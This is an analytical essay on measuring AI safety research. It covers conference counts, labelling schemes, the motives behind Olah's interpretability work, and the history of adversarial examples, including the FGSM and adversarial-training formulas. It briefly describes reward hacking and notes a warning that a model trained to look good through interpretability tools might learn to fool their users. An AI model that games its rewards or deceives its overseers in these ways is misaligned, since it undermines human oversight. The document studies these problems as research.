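| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

These are the latest published counts as of early October 2026. The last row covers only ICLR and ICML, because NeurIPS 2026 has not taken place yet.

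The number of safety papers grew 111-fold because the conferences accepted about 4.4 times as many papers and the safety share rose about 25-fold. The 25-fold figure is fragile because it depends on only nine safety papers from 2019. If the model had put two more 2019 papers in the safety class, the share would have grown about 20-fold. The growth since 2023, from 1.5% to 8.3%, is much more reliable because it starts from 101 papers.

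The tracker's compilers admit that the line between safety and its neighbouring classes is unclear, and they publish the model's reasoning for every paper so that others can check it. They adjusted the model's instructions until the results fitted their own criteria, and they report no measure of agreement with human coders. They wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk but did not, because they found that language models judge this poorly and that people sometimes disagree about it.

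The compilers also warn that conference papers are only part of safety research. Their count leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts. It includes only nine papers in eight years on AI control, which aims to keep a system from doing harm even if it is working against its developers. Counts like these measure how far safety topics have entered mainstream machine learning, which is their stated purpose.

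### Four contested areas under four rules

Research on explainability, adversarial robustness, fairness and privacy counts as safety research under some definitions but not others. Fairness and privacy usually count only under broad definitions.

| Scheme | Explainability | Adversarial robustness | Fairness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | Counts | Counts | Work on reducing bias counts, but arguments about what fairness means do not | Mostly excluded |
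| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Interpretability counts, but explainability has a separate class | A safety subdomain, with 298 papers | Separate class | No class or subdomain of its own |
| Toner and Acharya | Counts | Counts | Not one of their three areas | Not one of their three areas |
| *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* | Counts only if concern about TAI motivated it | Same condition | Same condition | Same condition |

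Two schemes that seem to agree can still treat the same paper differently. The tracker has a subdomain for adversarial robustness, but it cannot have counted much of that literature for 2019. Cohen's paper on randomized smoothing, *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* and *Adversarial Training for Free!* all appeared at ICML or NeurIPS that year. If the model had counted them, they would make up a third of the year's total. ETO's rule would normally count all three.

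The tracker's division between interpretability and explainability is also hard to apply, since both are meant to show why a model gave a particular answer. A method for highlighting the parts of an image that led to a classification could go in either category, depending on how the abstract describes it.

### Nine papers or 92

The tracker lists nine safety papers for 2019, while the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* lists 92 technical safety papers. The tracker covers only three conferences, but the database includes papers from any conference, as well as journal articles, preprints, theses and book chapters. The selection rules also differ, because the tracker's model reads only abstracts and would miss many papers that the database includes because of the motive behind them.

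The gap of 83 papers can be split into a part due to venues and a part due to rules. Let V be the number of the database's 92 papers that appeared at the tracker's three conferences in 2019. Then

83 = (92 − V) + (V − 9)

The first bracket is the effect of covering fewer venues, and the second is the effect of the different rules on papers from the same venues. If V were 30, venues would account for 62 papers and rules for 21. The curators do not report V. It would have to be at least 51, more than half the list, for rules to account for most of the gap. That seems unlikely for a collection with so many kinds of publication, so venues probably matter more.

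The rules may still differ on more papers than the second bracket suggests. If V were nine, the bracket would be zero, but the tracker's nine papers and the database's nine might still be completely different. The database is public, so anyone could settle this by looking up where the 92 appeared.

### Labelling by who employed or paid the authors

Labelling papers by employer requires only a list of organisations, but this rule is rarely used alone because large AI companies publish a lot of research unrelated to safety. IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, for example, starts with papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and keeps those relevant to developing AI without large-scale misuse or accidents. It found 80 such papers from January 2022 to July 2024.

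The tracker's compilers instead started with the papers the model had already labelled safety. They searched each paper's first page and acknowledgments for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and had a language model check every match. Of about 2,300 papers whose full text they could retrieve, about 600 had a verified link to something on the list. The figure was 5 of 9 in 2019 and 150 of 954 in 2026.

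The study describes the share of papers with a visible link to a safety organisation as shrinking slightly, which understates the drop from about a third over 2019 to 2025 to less than a sixth in 2026. It estimates that it missed around 10% of affiliations, too few to change this result much. Most of the growth in work on safety topics has come from people with no visible link to a safety organisation.

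Labelling by employer also depends on how papers are credited to organisations. Google DeepMind led 42 of the safety papers but had at least one author on 107. Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, led 46, more than DeepMind, partly because the compilers applied a looser rule to non-corporate organisations. Among charitable funders, Open Philanthropy was credited in 120 papers and the next largest, the Long-Term Future Fund, in 10. Labelling by funder would therefore depend heavily on one foundation's choices.

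Affiliation data can also change later. In ETO's earlier figures, roughly 13,500 of about 45,000 safety articles (30%) had an American author. The newer ETO tables list 11,829, even though they replace 2018 with 2024 and American output rose by 66% over the new period. ETO had revised how it matches authors to organisations between the two sets of figures, which may explain much of the fall.

### Why the counts do not reveal motive

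These counts are good evidence about size and growth, but little evidence about why anyone did the work. Safety topics were a tiny part of the main conferences in 2019 and are a noticeable part now, and no plausible correction to the labels would reverse that.

A researcher who studies how to trick chatbots into breaking their rules may be worried about advanced AI, need a publishable result, or have a company sponsor who wants fewer embarrassing outputs. The paper has the same topic in each case. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* reports an impression that most of the nearly 4,000 papers in its database come from people who are pursuing academic careers and not trying to make catastrophe less likely. Nobody asked the researchers about their motives, and nothing in the database could confirm or refute the impression.

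Employers and funders are somewhat better evidence, since people who care about safety are more likely to seek out organisations devoted to it. The lack of such an employer or funder is much weaker evidence that someone isn't motivated by safety. Most safety-motivated doctoral students have no tracked employer, and Steinhardt had complained about this in the database's treatment of Hendrycks. The tracker's compilers conclude that the field should help existing researchers interested in safety do better work, but they cannot identify those researchers from their data.

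The choice between the two labels affects how most of the 2026 papers are classified, since 804 of the 954 have a safety topic but no link to a safety organisation. If one of these papers turns out to be important for controlling advanced AI, a coder using topic would count it as a success for safety research, while a coder using employer or funder would count it as a contribution from outside safety research.

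## Interpretability researchers whose safety concerns were not in their papers

Interpretability is the largest subdomain in the conference tracker's count. Some of its researchers had no known interest in safety, while others were interested but did not mention it in their papers. Chris Olah's record best illustrates how hard it is to tell the two groups apart, because he has published on interpretability since 2014 and discussed his reasons in several long interviews.

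### How feature visualisation works

Much of Olah's work uses feature visualisation, which produces a picture of what part of a neural network responds to. A network consists of many units, often called neurons, and each responds more strongly to some images than to others. Researchers adjust random noise step by step, as for the bananas in *Inceptionism*, but here they aim to excite one chosen unit. At each step they calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's response and nudge the pixel in the direction that raises it, until they arrive at an image x*:

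x* = argmax_x [a(x) − λR(x)]

a(x) is how strongly the unit responds to image x, R(x) is a penalty for images that don't look like photographs, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

Researchers could instead search a collection of photographs for those that excite the unit. But if a unit responds to photographs of dogs on lawns, it may be detecting the dogs or the grass. In a 2021 80,000 Hours interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah explained that optimisation avoids this problem, since everything in the final image is there because it raised the response. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), he compared the optimised images to variable names in a computer program, which suggest what a variable holds but do not guarantee it.

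Saliency maps use a similar calculation to explain the classification of one photograph. For each pixel x_j, researchers compute

s_j = |∂S_c/∂x_j|

where S_c is the network's score for a category such as "dog". They leave the photograph unchanged and highlight the pixels with the largest values, which are the ones that affect the score most.

Dumitru Erhan and colleagues optimised inputs in 2009, and Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman presented input optimisation and saliency maps together in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). They used the maps to locate objects in photographs, although they had trained the network only to classify them. DeepDream can start from an ordinary photograph and excite a whole layer at once, so that a cloud that looks slightly like a bird gradually turns into one.

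An engineer looking for classification errors, an artist, and a researcher who fears that a future system will deceive its developers could all use the same method. After DeepDream, neuroscientists wrote to Olah's team to ask whether it could help explain what people see on drugs. A coder therefore can't determine motive from the method and has to look for other evidence.

### Olah's record by date

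Olah turned to machine learning in about 2013, after a year of working on 3D printers. In a second interview from 2021, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he recalled being obsessed with how networks could do things nobody knew how to program, and with how nobody knew what was going on inside them. He did not mention safety as a reason for the switch.

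His early blog posts fit this account. In *Visualizing Representations* (January 2015), he compared neural networks to telescopes and argued that pictures of what they learn teach people about the data as well as the network. A coder reading it at the time would have labelled it not safety-motivated. Four years later, *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* quoted the same passage to illustrate "microscope AI", the idea that people could inspect what a powerful system has learned instead of letting it act in the world. Olah may have had something like this in mind in 2015, but the passage is about data, and a reader who already knows the later idea will easily see it there.

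DeepDream followed in June 2015. Mordvintsev and colleagues said they were motivated by how surprisingly little people understood about why some models work and others do not. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) released the code two weeks later in *DeepDream*, describing it as a tool for understanding networks that had also produced beautiful art. By Olah's later account, Mordvintsev discovered the effect and gave a talk about it, and Olah was so excited that he dropped his other projects to join in. Because the work already existed when Olah joined, it would pass as undirected research under the counterfactual test even if he had privately been worried about advanced AI. Most of what is known about the three authors' motives also concerns only one of them.

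The label changes a year and four days after the DeepDream article, when Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper describes five research problems concerning accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may come from poor design. One is reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Olah (2016) announced the paper himself in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, where he called most earlier discussion of the subject hypothetical and speculative, and wanted to ground it in real machine learning research. From then on, any coder could have known that he cared about safety.

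But the paper did not connect this concern to Olah's own speciality. It listed understanding what complicated systems are doing as a neighbouring topic, alongside fairness and privacy, not as one of its five problems. A coder in 2016 would have had good evidence that Olah was concerned about safety, but almost none that this concern motivated his research on visualisation.

*Feature Visualization*, which Olah, Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert published in November 2017, is therefore harder to label than DeepDream. They wrote of a growing sense that people need to be able to interpret neural networks, but didn't give AI safety as the reason. A coder who considers only the article will mark it as not safety-motivated, but one who also considers *Concrete Problems* may reason that Olah, who had publicly worried about accidents the year before, probably had them partly in mind.

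The evidence got stronger in March 2018 with *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. Olah and Satyanarayan announced it with a hope for "deeper human understanding of neural networks", which suggests curiosity. But in one passage of the article, Olah and his co-authors suggested that people could use interpretability tools to give a model feedback on how it reaches decisions, so that it makes the right ones for the right reasons. They also warned that training a model to look good through these tools might teach it to fool the people using them. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had published an influential method for learning from human feedback the previous year, so a well-informed coder would have recognised the concern. The passage qualifies the article if any safety motive is enough, but a coder who requires safety to be the main motive would exclude it, because the passage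 is a small part of an article about interfaces.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, wrote the 2019 account of Olah's views after long discussions with him. He said at the start that everything in it was his own interpretation and not necessarily what Olah believed, and that these views had not really been recorded before. The second claim was mostly right, although the 2018 passage on feedback, which he quoted, had recorded one of them.

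Besides auditing, feedback and microscope AI, discussed above, the account described a fourth way interpretability might help with AGI. This was deliberate design, in which developers would improve models by understanding why they work instead of trying one technique after another. Hubinger also described a game that Olah's team was using to test its tools. One researcher secretly alters a network, for example so that it classifies pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles, and another has to find the alteration using only interpretability tools. A coder who saw this game without reading the account might have taken it for ordinary quality control.

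By 2021 Olah was giving both reasons under his own name. He told 80,000 Hours that he cared about what happens inside neural networks "for safety reasons", and also because it seemed like a crazy thing about the world and he wanted to understand it. In his 2023 talk he set out the ambitious safety goal of showing that a model would never deliberately do some harmful thing in any situation. He then said he was most emotionally motivated by his belief that neural networks are full of beautiful structure.

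The labels depend on how much evidence the coder accepts:

| Date | Work | Its text alone | Everything public at the time | With later testimony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | *Visualizing Representations* | Not safety | Not safety | No evidence of a safety motive |
| June 2015 | *Inceptionism* (DeepDream) | Not safety | Not safety | No evidence of a safety motive |
| June 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Safety | Safety | Safety |
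| November 2017 | *Feature Visualization* | Not safety | Unclear | Probably safety in part |
| March 2018 | *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* | Safety if one passage is enough | Safety in part | Safety in part |

### When the concern began

The earliest dated sign in these articles and interviews that Olah was worried about AI safety is *Concrete Problems*, from June 2016. He must have been worried before it appeared, since writing it took time, but nothing shows whether his concern began a few months or several years earlier.

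Olah knew people who might have given it to him. He was friends with Dario Amodei by 2012 or 2013, when Amodei was a graduate student donating much of his stipend to GiveWell, a charity evaluator. They had dinner with its co-founder Holden Karnofsky, whose foundation, Open Philanthropy, later became a major funder of AI safety. But Olah remembers them talking about 3D printers, which Karnofsky did not think were valuable to work on. When the interviewer asked whether Karnofsky had steered him towards machine learning, Olah said no, and that he was excited about the field for other reasons. Amodei later joined Google, where he and Olah had neighbouring desks and co-wrote *Concrete Problems*.

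Olah also mentioned in passing that he had become more sympathetic to national security concerns as he thought more about existential risk, biology "and even AI". This suggests that his concern grew over time, but he did not say when.

People who know Olah's work well have labelled his early years differently. The 80,000 Hours interviewer introduced him as having contributed to the alignment problem in one form or another for about eight years, which would date back to 2013 and include DeepDream. Olah did not correct this, but he was answering a question about the nature of the problem and was not asked when he became interested in it. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, one of the company's founders listed DeepDream with GPT-3 as work the team was known for, then named *Concrete Problems* and a study of multimodal neurons as safety research its members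 had also done. Multimodal neurons are units that respond to the same idea in pictures and in written words, such as a unit for both Spider-Man and his name. Olah worked on both that study and DeepDream, and both involved finding out what units respond to. A passing remark is weak evidence, but it suggests that even a colleague did not think of DeepDream as safety research.

### Researchers who gave other reasons

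Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman gave no safety reason for their 2013 paper, and there is no known evidence that they had one. The same is true of Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, whose *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) traced a unit's response back to the pixels that caused it. They complained that without a clear understanding of how networks work, improving them comes down to trial and error.

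Hubinger's account of deliberate design starts from almost the same complaint. The hope was that replacing trial and error with understanding would make systems safer, because designers who know why a model works would also know how it might fail. Hubinger conceded that this would probably speed up AI capabilities too, and reported Olah's bet that the benefits would outweigh that harm. A stated wish to design networks deliberately could therefore come from a researcher motivated by safety or from one who was not.

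Zeiler later founded Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition. He may have had commercial motives in 2013, just as Olah may have had safety motives in 2015, but their later careers don't establish either. Olah has also said much more about his motives. Nobody seems to have questioned Simonyan or Zeiler at similar length about why they studied what networks learn, so "no known safety motive" partly reflects whom interviewers chose to ask.

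Other researchers put safety in their papers as one reason among several. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), argued that people need explanations when they cannot fully specify what they want from a system. Their examples included scientific understanding, ethics, and safety, where nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail. They cited *Concrete Problems* among the works on safety. A rule that accepts any mention of safety would include their paper. But Doshi-Velez and Kim were explaining why people need interpretability, which doesn't tell us why they chose to work on it. A coder who treats every reason given for a field as the author's own motive will label many papers as safety-motivated that may not be.

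### When a label marks a community

Papers often omit private motives, so a coder might look for signs that the authors belong to a community concerned with safety. The phrase "mechanistic interpretability" looks like a good sign. Olah used it for his attempts to reverse-engineer networks into something like readable program code.

In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe found that researchers use the word "mechanistic" in four ways. The narrow technical sense covers work that makes causal claims about how a model produces its behaviour, and the broad technical sense covers any study of a model's internals. The narrow cultural sense refers to a community that grew up around work like Olah's and had close ties to AI safety. The broad cultural sense covers the whole field of interpretability, including natural language processing researchers who were studying the internals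 of language models before that community formed.

Two groups of researchers can thus use the same method while only one calls its work mechanistic, because they read different literature and know different people. The word is useful to a coder because it suggests membership in a community with close ties to AI safety, whose members are more likely to have a safety motive. It becomes less useful as other researchers adopt it. Saphra and Wiegreffe explain why the older community in language processing has embraced the term, and a researcher there who uses it may have no interest in catastrophic risk.

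Olah, as Hubinger understood him, hoped to draw more machine learning researchers into interpretability through attractions mostly unrelated to safety. Researchers without much computing power could still make discoveries, there were plenty of easy results left, and the work was closer to traditional science than chasing benchmark scores. Hubinger described *Distill*, the journal Olah helped found, as partly a way to give such researchers academic credit. In his career interview, Olah emphasised a different purpose, explaining research clearly so that newcomers would not have to struggle with bad explanations. If the journal did attract people to the field, some of them wrote papers out of curiosity that would not exist without somebody else's worry about AGI. Those papers were not safety-motivated if the authors' own reasons count, but they might qualify under the counterfactual test.

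Researchers now discuss their reasons much more openly. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Lee Sharkey and colleagues describe both scientific and engineering goals, including greater assurance about how AI systems will behave. Google DeepMind's interpretability team explicitly ties its projects to whether AGI goes well, while David Bau defends curiosity as a motive. Amodei's 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* is mainly about safety, but he also expected interpretability to give Anthropic a commercial advantage in industries that have to explain their decisions. Coders of recent papers therefore have less reason to worry about hidden safety motives and more to worry about exaggerated ones, because safety has become a respectable and fundable reason to give.

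### How far to trust later testimony

People tend to remember their past reasons in a way that fits who they have become. Olah gave his 2021 interviews to 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address problems such as AI risk. At the time, he was helping to start Anthropic, a company focused on the safety of large models. Someone in his position had a strong incentive to describe his early work as the start of a long effort to make AI safe.

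He mostly did not claim that safety motivated his early work. He said that he was fascinated by the field in his first years, that many of his early attempts failed, and that DeepDream got attention before he and his colleagues properly understood what they had found. He also explained that a researcher can find neglected problems either by caring about something others don't, such as safety, or by having an insight they lack. He said a lot of what he was doing relied on an insight, his belief that people could really understand neural networks if they put in enough effort. People are more believable when they pass up credit, so his account is fairly good evidence that curiosity led him into the field, though he may also have had a safety motive that he had no occasion to mention.

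There is also evidence that researchers had reasons to keep quiet. Olah recalled that his colleagues at Google were confused when he tried to talk about effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and takes AI risk seriously. In *Building Anthropic*, a filmed conversation the company published in 2024, Anthropic's co-founders recalled that ambitious claims about AI had been unwelcome in the field, and one said that in 2014 "there were just some things you couldn't say". Another recalled talking to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing *Concrete Problems*, and described the paper as almost a political project. *Concrete Problems* was meant to present problems that people already agreed were reasonable.

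These are also memories, and founders of a safety company might like to remember themselves as outsiders. But some evidence from the time supports them. In an August 2016 podcast with Amodei, the Future of Life Institute (2016) discussed researchers who insisted on keeping talks to short-term issues, and the host could not see why anyone would object to solving a problem early. When Olah announced *Concrete Problems* that June, he had to distinguish the paper from speculation. Researchers may also have left safety out of their papers for a more ordinary reason. Work that might help with catastrophic risks usually helps with smaller problems too, and those are easier to explain to a reviewer.

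The effect of this climate on a label can be worked out roughly. Suppose a coder believes, before reading a 2015 interpretability paper, that there is a 20% chance that its authors had a private safety motive, and that authors without one never mention safety. The paper does not mention it. If 90% of the authors who had such a motive would have kept quiet, the chance that these authors had one becomes

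(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 18%

If only 30% of researchers with a safety motive would have kept quiet about it, the estimated probability that a silent researcher had one drops from 20% to about 7%. In a hostile climate, where most of them would have kept quiet, the estimate stays close to 20% but never rises above it. Fear of seeming strange is a good reason not to treat silence as proof that there was no safety motive, but it is not evidence that there was one.

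### The case for each way of coding

The best argument for using only the text is that it treats researchers such as Zeiler and Olah the same way, whatever they did later and however many interviews they gave. Another coder can also check the result. The drawback is that *Feature Visualization* then counts as evidence for undirected research, although one of its authors had publicly expressed concern about safety 17 months earlier.

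Using everything public at the time would correct that mistake without relying on memory. It also lets the coder consider a researcher's other publications, but this can easily go too far. In October 2016, four months after *Concrete Problems*, Augustus Odena, Vincent Dumoulin and Olah published an article on why images made by neural networks often have checkerboard patterns. A coder who treats everything Olah wrote after *Concrete Problems* as safety-motivated would have to include it. The 2016 declaration shows that he cared about safety, but a coder still needs some reason to connect that concern to a particular project. The text of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* provides one. For *Feature Visualization*, the coder has to infer the connection from the works before and after it, but the inference is a good one because *Building Blocks* built directly on its technique.

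Later testimony is important evidence of what motivates useful research, but it exists for only a few people. If coders search the interviews of famous safety researchers but don't seek testimony from anyone else, they will find hidden safety motives mainly among people they already associate with safety. It would be fairer to ask every listed author the same questions, including co-authors such as Mordvintsev, and to ask when each motive began.

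Until someone does that, a coder can record the stated motive and the later testimony separately and use "unknown" where neither is informative. DeepDream would then have a stated motive of curiosity, later testimony that supports it, and no evidence of a safety motive in 2015. *Feature Visualization* would have the same kind of stated motive but probably a private safety motive too, so whether it belongs in the payoff record would depend on which motive the coder uses.

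## Adversarial examples between security, generalisation and safety

Interpretability papers can be hard to classify because researchers may have left out their real reasons for the work. Many papers on adversarial examples do state a motive in the opening paragraph, usually security, but their experiments often have little to do with it. The field also grew out of several groups with different goals, and later histories put all their papers on one timeline.

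### Spam filters and malware

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) started from the problem of spammers evading filters. A spam filter learns from past email which words suggest spam. Once it is running, spammers insert innocent words and break up suspicious ones until someone rebuilds the filter by hand. Dalvi and colleagues saw the same arms race in fraud detection, network intrusion and counter-terrorism.

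They described the problem as a game in which each side has its own costs and gains. A spammer gains when a message gets through but pays for every change, partly because a heavily disguised advertisement no longer sells anything. The spammer will therefore change a message x into x′ only if

W(x, x′) < ΔU

where W is the total cost of the changes and ΔU is the gain from getting the message through. The designers then choose the filter that works best against a spammer who reasons this way. In experiments on spam it greatly outperformed an ordinary filter. To make the calculation possible, Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer knew exactly how the filter worked. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called this unrealistic and studied how much an attacker could find out instead. Complaints about implausible attackers are almost as old as the field.

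Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) extended this work to more kinds of classifier, including neural networks, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper that they reposted in 2017. They wanted designers to find weaknesses before attackers did, measure the damage, and prepare countermeasures. They mainly tested software that detects malicious PDF files, and found it easy to evade. Someone disguising a malicious PDF cannot simply delete content from it, so they did not let their simulated attacker do so.

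A coder who reads only the text would label both papers as security research, which makes them safety-motivated in the broad sense but not the narrow one.

### A surprise about image recognition

Google researcher Christian Szegedy, Wojciech Zaremba and their colleagues did not have an attacker in mind when they wrote *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). The paper reported two unexpected findings, and the less famous one concerns interpretability. Earlier researchers had tried to understand single units by collecting the images that activated them most. Szegedy and colleagues found that the images that activated a random mixture of units had just as much in common, which suggested that single units might be the wrong thing to interpret. Rob Fergus, one of the co-authors, had also published work with Matthew Zeiler that year on visualising units.

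The other oddity was that they could change a photograph too slightly for a person to notice and make the network give it almost any label they chose. In one set of examples, the network labelled every altered picture an ostrich. They defined the problem as finding the smallest change r that produces a chosen wrong label l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l

Here x is the original image, f is the classifier, ‖r‖₂ is the overall size of the change r, and x + r must still be a valid image.

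The calculated changes caused far more errors than random noise. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still classified 51% correctly. It classified none correctly with the calculated changes, which were less than a tenth as large. The changes also fooled other networks. The researchers split 60,000 digits into two halves and trained separate networks on each. Changes designed for one network, enlarged somewhat, caused a 43% error rate in a network trained on the other half, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

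They wanted to know how a network that generalises well, meaning it performs well on pictures it has never seen, could fail on pictures almost identical to ones it gets right. They also mixed adversarial examples into the training data, which brought a small network's error on new digits below 1.2%, compared with about 1.3% for dropout, a standard way to keep networks from memorising their training data. They gave understanding and accuracy as their reasons and did not mention security.

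Ian Goodfellow, one of Szegedy's co-authors, treated the findings of Szegedy's group and Biggio's group as concurrent in his 2018 lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts*. Biggio's paper came out earlier in 2013, but Goodfellow's first written record of Szegedy's result is an email from 2012. He also suggested that the subject took off when it did because, before about 2013, image classifiers made so many ordinary mistakes that a strange one was not interesting.

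### The fast gradient sign method and adversarial training

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that even the simplest models are vulnerable to adversarial examples, because many tiny changes to an input can add up to a large change in the output. Most people had previously blamed the complexity of neural networks.

Suppose a linear model decides whether a picture shows a cat by multiplying each pixel by a weight and adding up the results. It answers "cat" if the total is above zero. If nobody may change any pixel by more than ε, the most that anyone can lower the total is

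ε‖w‖₁ = ε × m × n

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights, m is their average size, and n is the number of pixels.

Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels, each weight is +0.01 or −0.01, and the total is 0.5, so the model correctly answers "cat". Let ε be 0.007, which is about the smallest step the image format can record and is the value Goodfellow and colleagues used to make one network classify a panda as a gibbon. If every pixel moves by ε in the direction that lowers the total, the total falls by 0.007 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 0.7, to −0.2, and the model answers "not a cat". If each pixel moves by ε in a random direction, the changes mostly cancel out and the total typically moves by only about 0.007. In a picture with 100 pixels, the total could fall by at most 0.007, so the answer would stay the same.

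A neural network has no single list of weights for its pixels, but the gradient, the pixel-by-pixel calculation behind saliency maps, serves the same purpose for small changes. Goodfellow and colleagues applied it to the network's error in the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here η is the change to the image x, θ is the network's parameters, y is the correct label, and J is the error that training reduces. The sign function keeps only the direction of change for each pixel, so every pixel changes by exactly ε. On handwritten digits, with a much larger ε of 0.25, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

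The formula took little enough computation to use during training, which had been impractical with the method from 2013. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on ordinary and altered images in equal measure. One network's error on ordinary digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network averaged 0.78%, about as good as the best comparable result at the time. The larger network's error on altered digits fell to 17.9%, but when it misclassified one, it was still 81.4% confident on average.

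Researchers usually write the idea behind adversarial training as a min-max objective:

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part finds the change δ that causes the most error while moving no pixel by more than ε. The outer part adjusts the parameters to minimise this worst-case error, averaged over the data (E). In the linear example, a common measure of error for a true cat with total s is ln(1 + e^(−s)), which gives 0.47 for the original picture and 0.80 for the altered one. Ordinary training would minimise the first error, while adversarial training minimises the second. It can do so by raising the total on cat pictures above 0.7 or by shrinking the weights so that the worst-case change lowers the total by less.

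Readers can't infer a researcher's motive from the adversarial training objective. Goodfellow and colleagues offered three ways to understand adversarial training: as a game against an adversary, as a guard against the worst effects of random noise, and as a way for a model to request labels for difficult new points. Only the first involves an attacker. Biggio and colleagues cited earlier min-max methods from security research.

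Later histories hide these differences. Goodfellow's workshop slides, *Adversarial Machine Learning for Security and Privacy* (2017), listed Dalvi, Biggio, Szegedy and his own 2014 paper on one timeline and described the last as a "cheap, closed form attack". The 2014 paper had presented the same formula mainly as a way to explain the effect and to make adversarial training practical. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a review of ten years of research, also connected the work on deep networks to older security research, though it described the two lines as apparently different. A coder who relied on either account could easily label all four papers as security research.

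### Two labels in one sentence

OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), which Goodfellow co-wrote, uses both the security and safety labels, calling adversarial examples "a good aspect of security to work on" because they are a concrete problem in AI safety that researchers can address in the short term.

The post gives a reason for each label. The security reason is that someone could alter a stop sign so that a self-driving car reads it as a different sign. The safety reason is that adversarial examples show even simple systems already behaving in ways nobody intended, and making sure that systems far more intelligent than people behave as intended is a much harder problem. On this argument, a misread photograph matters to narrow safety even without an attacker, because it is a small, measurable case of that larger problem.

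| Work | Main reason given | Broad safety? | Narrow safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalvi and colleagues, 2004 | Keep spam filters and fraud detectors working | Yes | No |
| Biggio and colleagues, 2013 | Find weaknesses before attackers do | Yes | No |
| Szegedy and colleagues, 2013 | Understand how networks represent images | No | No |
| Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014 | Explain the effect and improve accuracy | No | No |
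| OpenAI, 2017 | Study a security problem as a concrete case of AI safety | Yes | Yes |

Szegedy co-wrote both papers that gave no safety reason, and Goodfellow co-wrote those two and the OpenAI post. A coder who labels authors would have to choose one label for Goodfellow's work from 2013 to 2017. If the coder labels papers instead, they have to decide whether the 2017 post shows what he was thinking in 2014. The post is weak evidence of that, because by 2017 he was writing for OpenAI, which was founded only at the end of 2015 and had safety in its mission.

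### Defences against attackers nobody had met

By 2018 many researchers were describing their published defences against adversarial examples as security work. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked whether the security reasons were sound. They listed 70 papers that assumed a model is more secure if it resists small changes. One of their examples of how such papers present the problem is the phrase "major security concern in real-world applications". Goodfellow was also a co-author of this paper, and the list includes at least three of his own.

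Almost all of these papers used the same rules. The attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change it only slightly, usually by no more than ε per pixel. Gilmer and colleagues compared these rules with what real attackers can do, and sorted attackers by the limits they face:

- some must make a change that nobody could detect
- some may change an input freely as long as its content survives, such as someone streaming a boxing match illegally
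- some need an input that merely looks unsuspicious
- some must deliver a particular payload, such as an advertisement or a working virus
- some face no limits, such as a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone

In "Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (2018), Gilmer et al. found convincing real cases of every kind of attack they considered except undetectable changes to an input, the kind that most closely matched the rules used in most defence papers.

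Gilmer and colleagues also examined the popular scenarios, asking whether someone with the stated goal would choose the method in the papers, and usually concluded that they would not. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning. A car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind blows them down. Malware authors have no reason to start from a random virus and change it only a little. At a guarded checkpoint, an impostor would prefer a disguise that also fooled the guard.

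Some defences could even make a system less secure. Many of them increased errors on ordinary images, which helps any attacker who keeps trying ordinary images until one is misclassified. For one defence on photographs, Gilmer and colleagues give a break-even point of 7.1%, meaning that the defence is worth using only if attackers supply at least that share of the images. In general, a defence that loses a points of accuracy on ordinary images and gains b points under attack is worth using when the share of attacked images exceeds a / (a + b). A break-even point of 7.1% means that b is about 13 times a. To use this calculation, a designer has to estimate how often attacks happen, and defence papers rarely discussed real systems in enough detail to help.

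Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence for handwritten digits against changes that were larger than the usual rules allowed but left the digits easy to read, and it failed on every image. They also noted that later researchers had found 18 published defences to be weaker than first reported.

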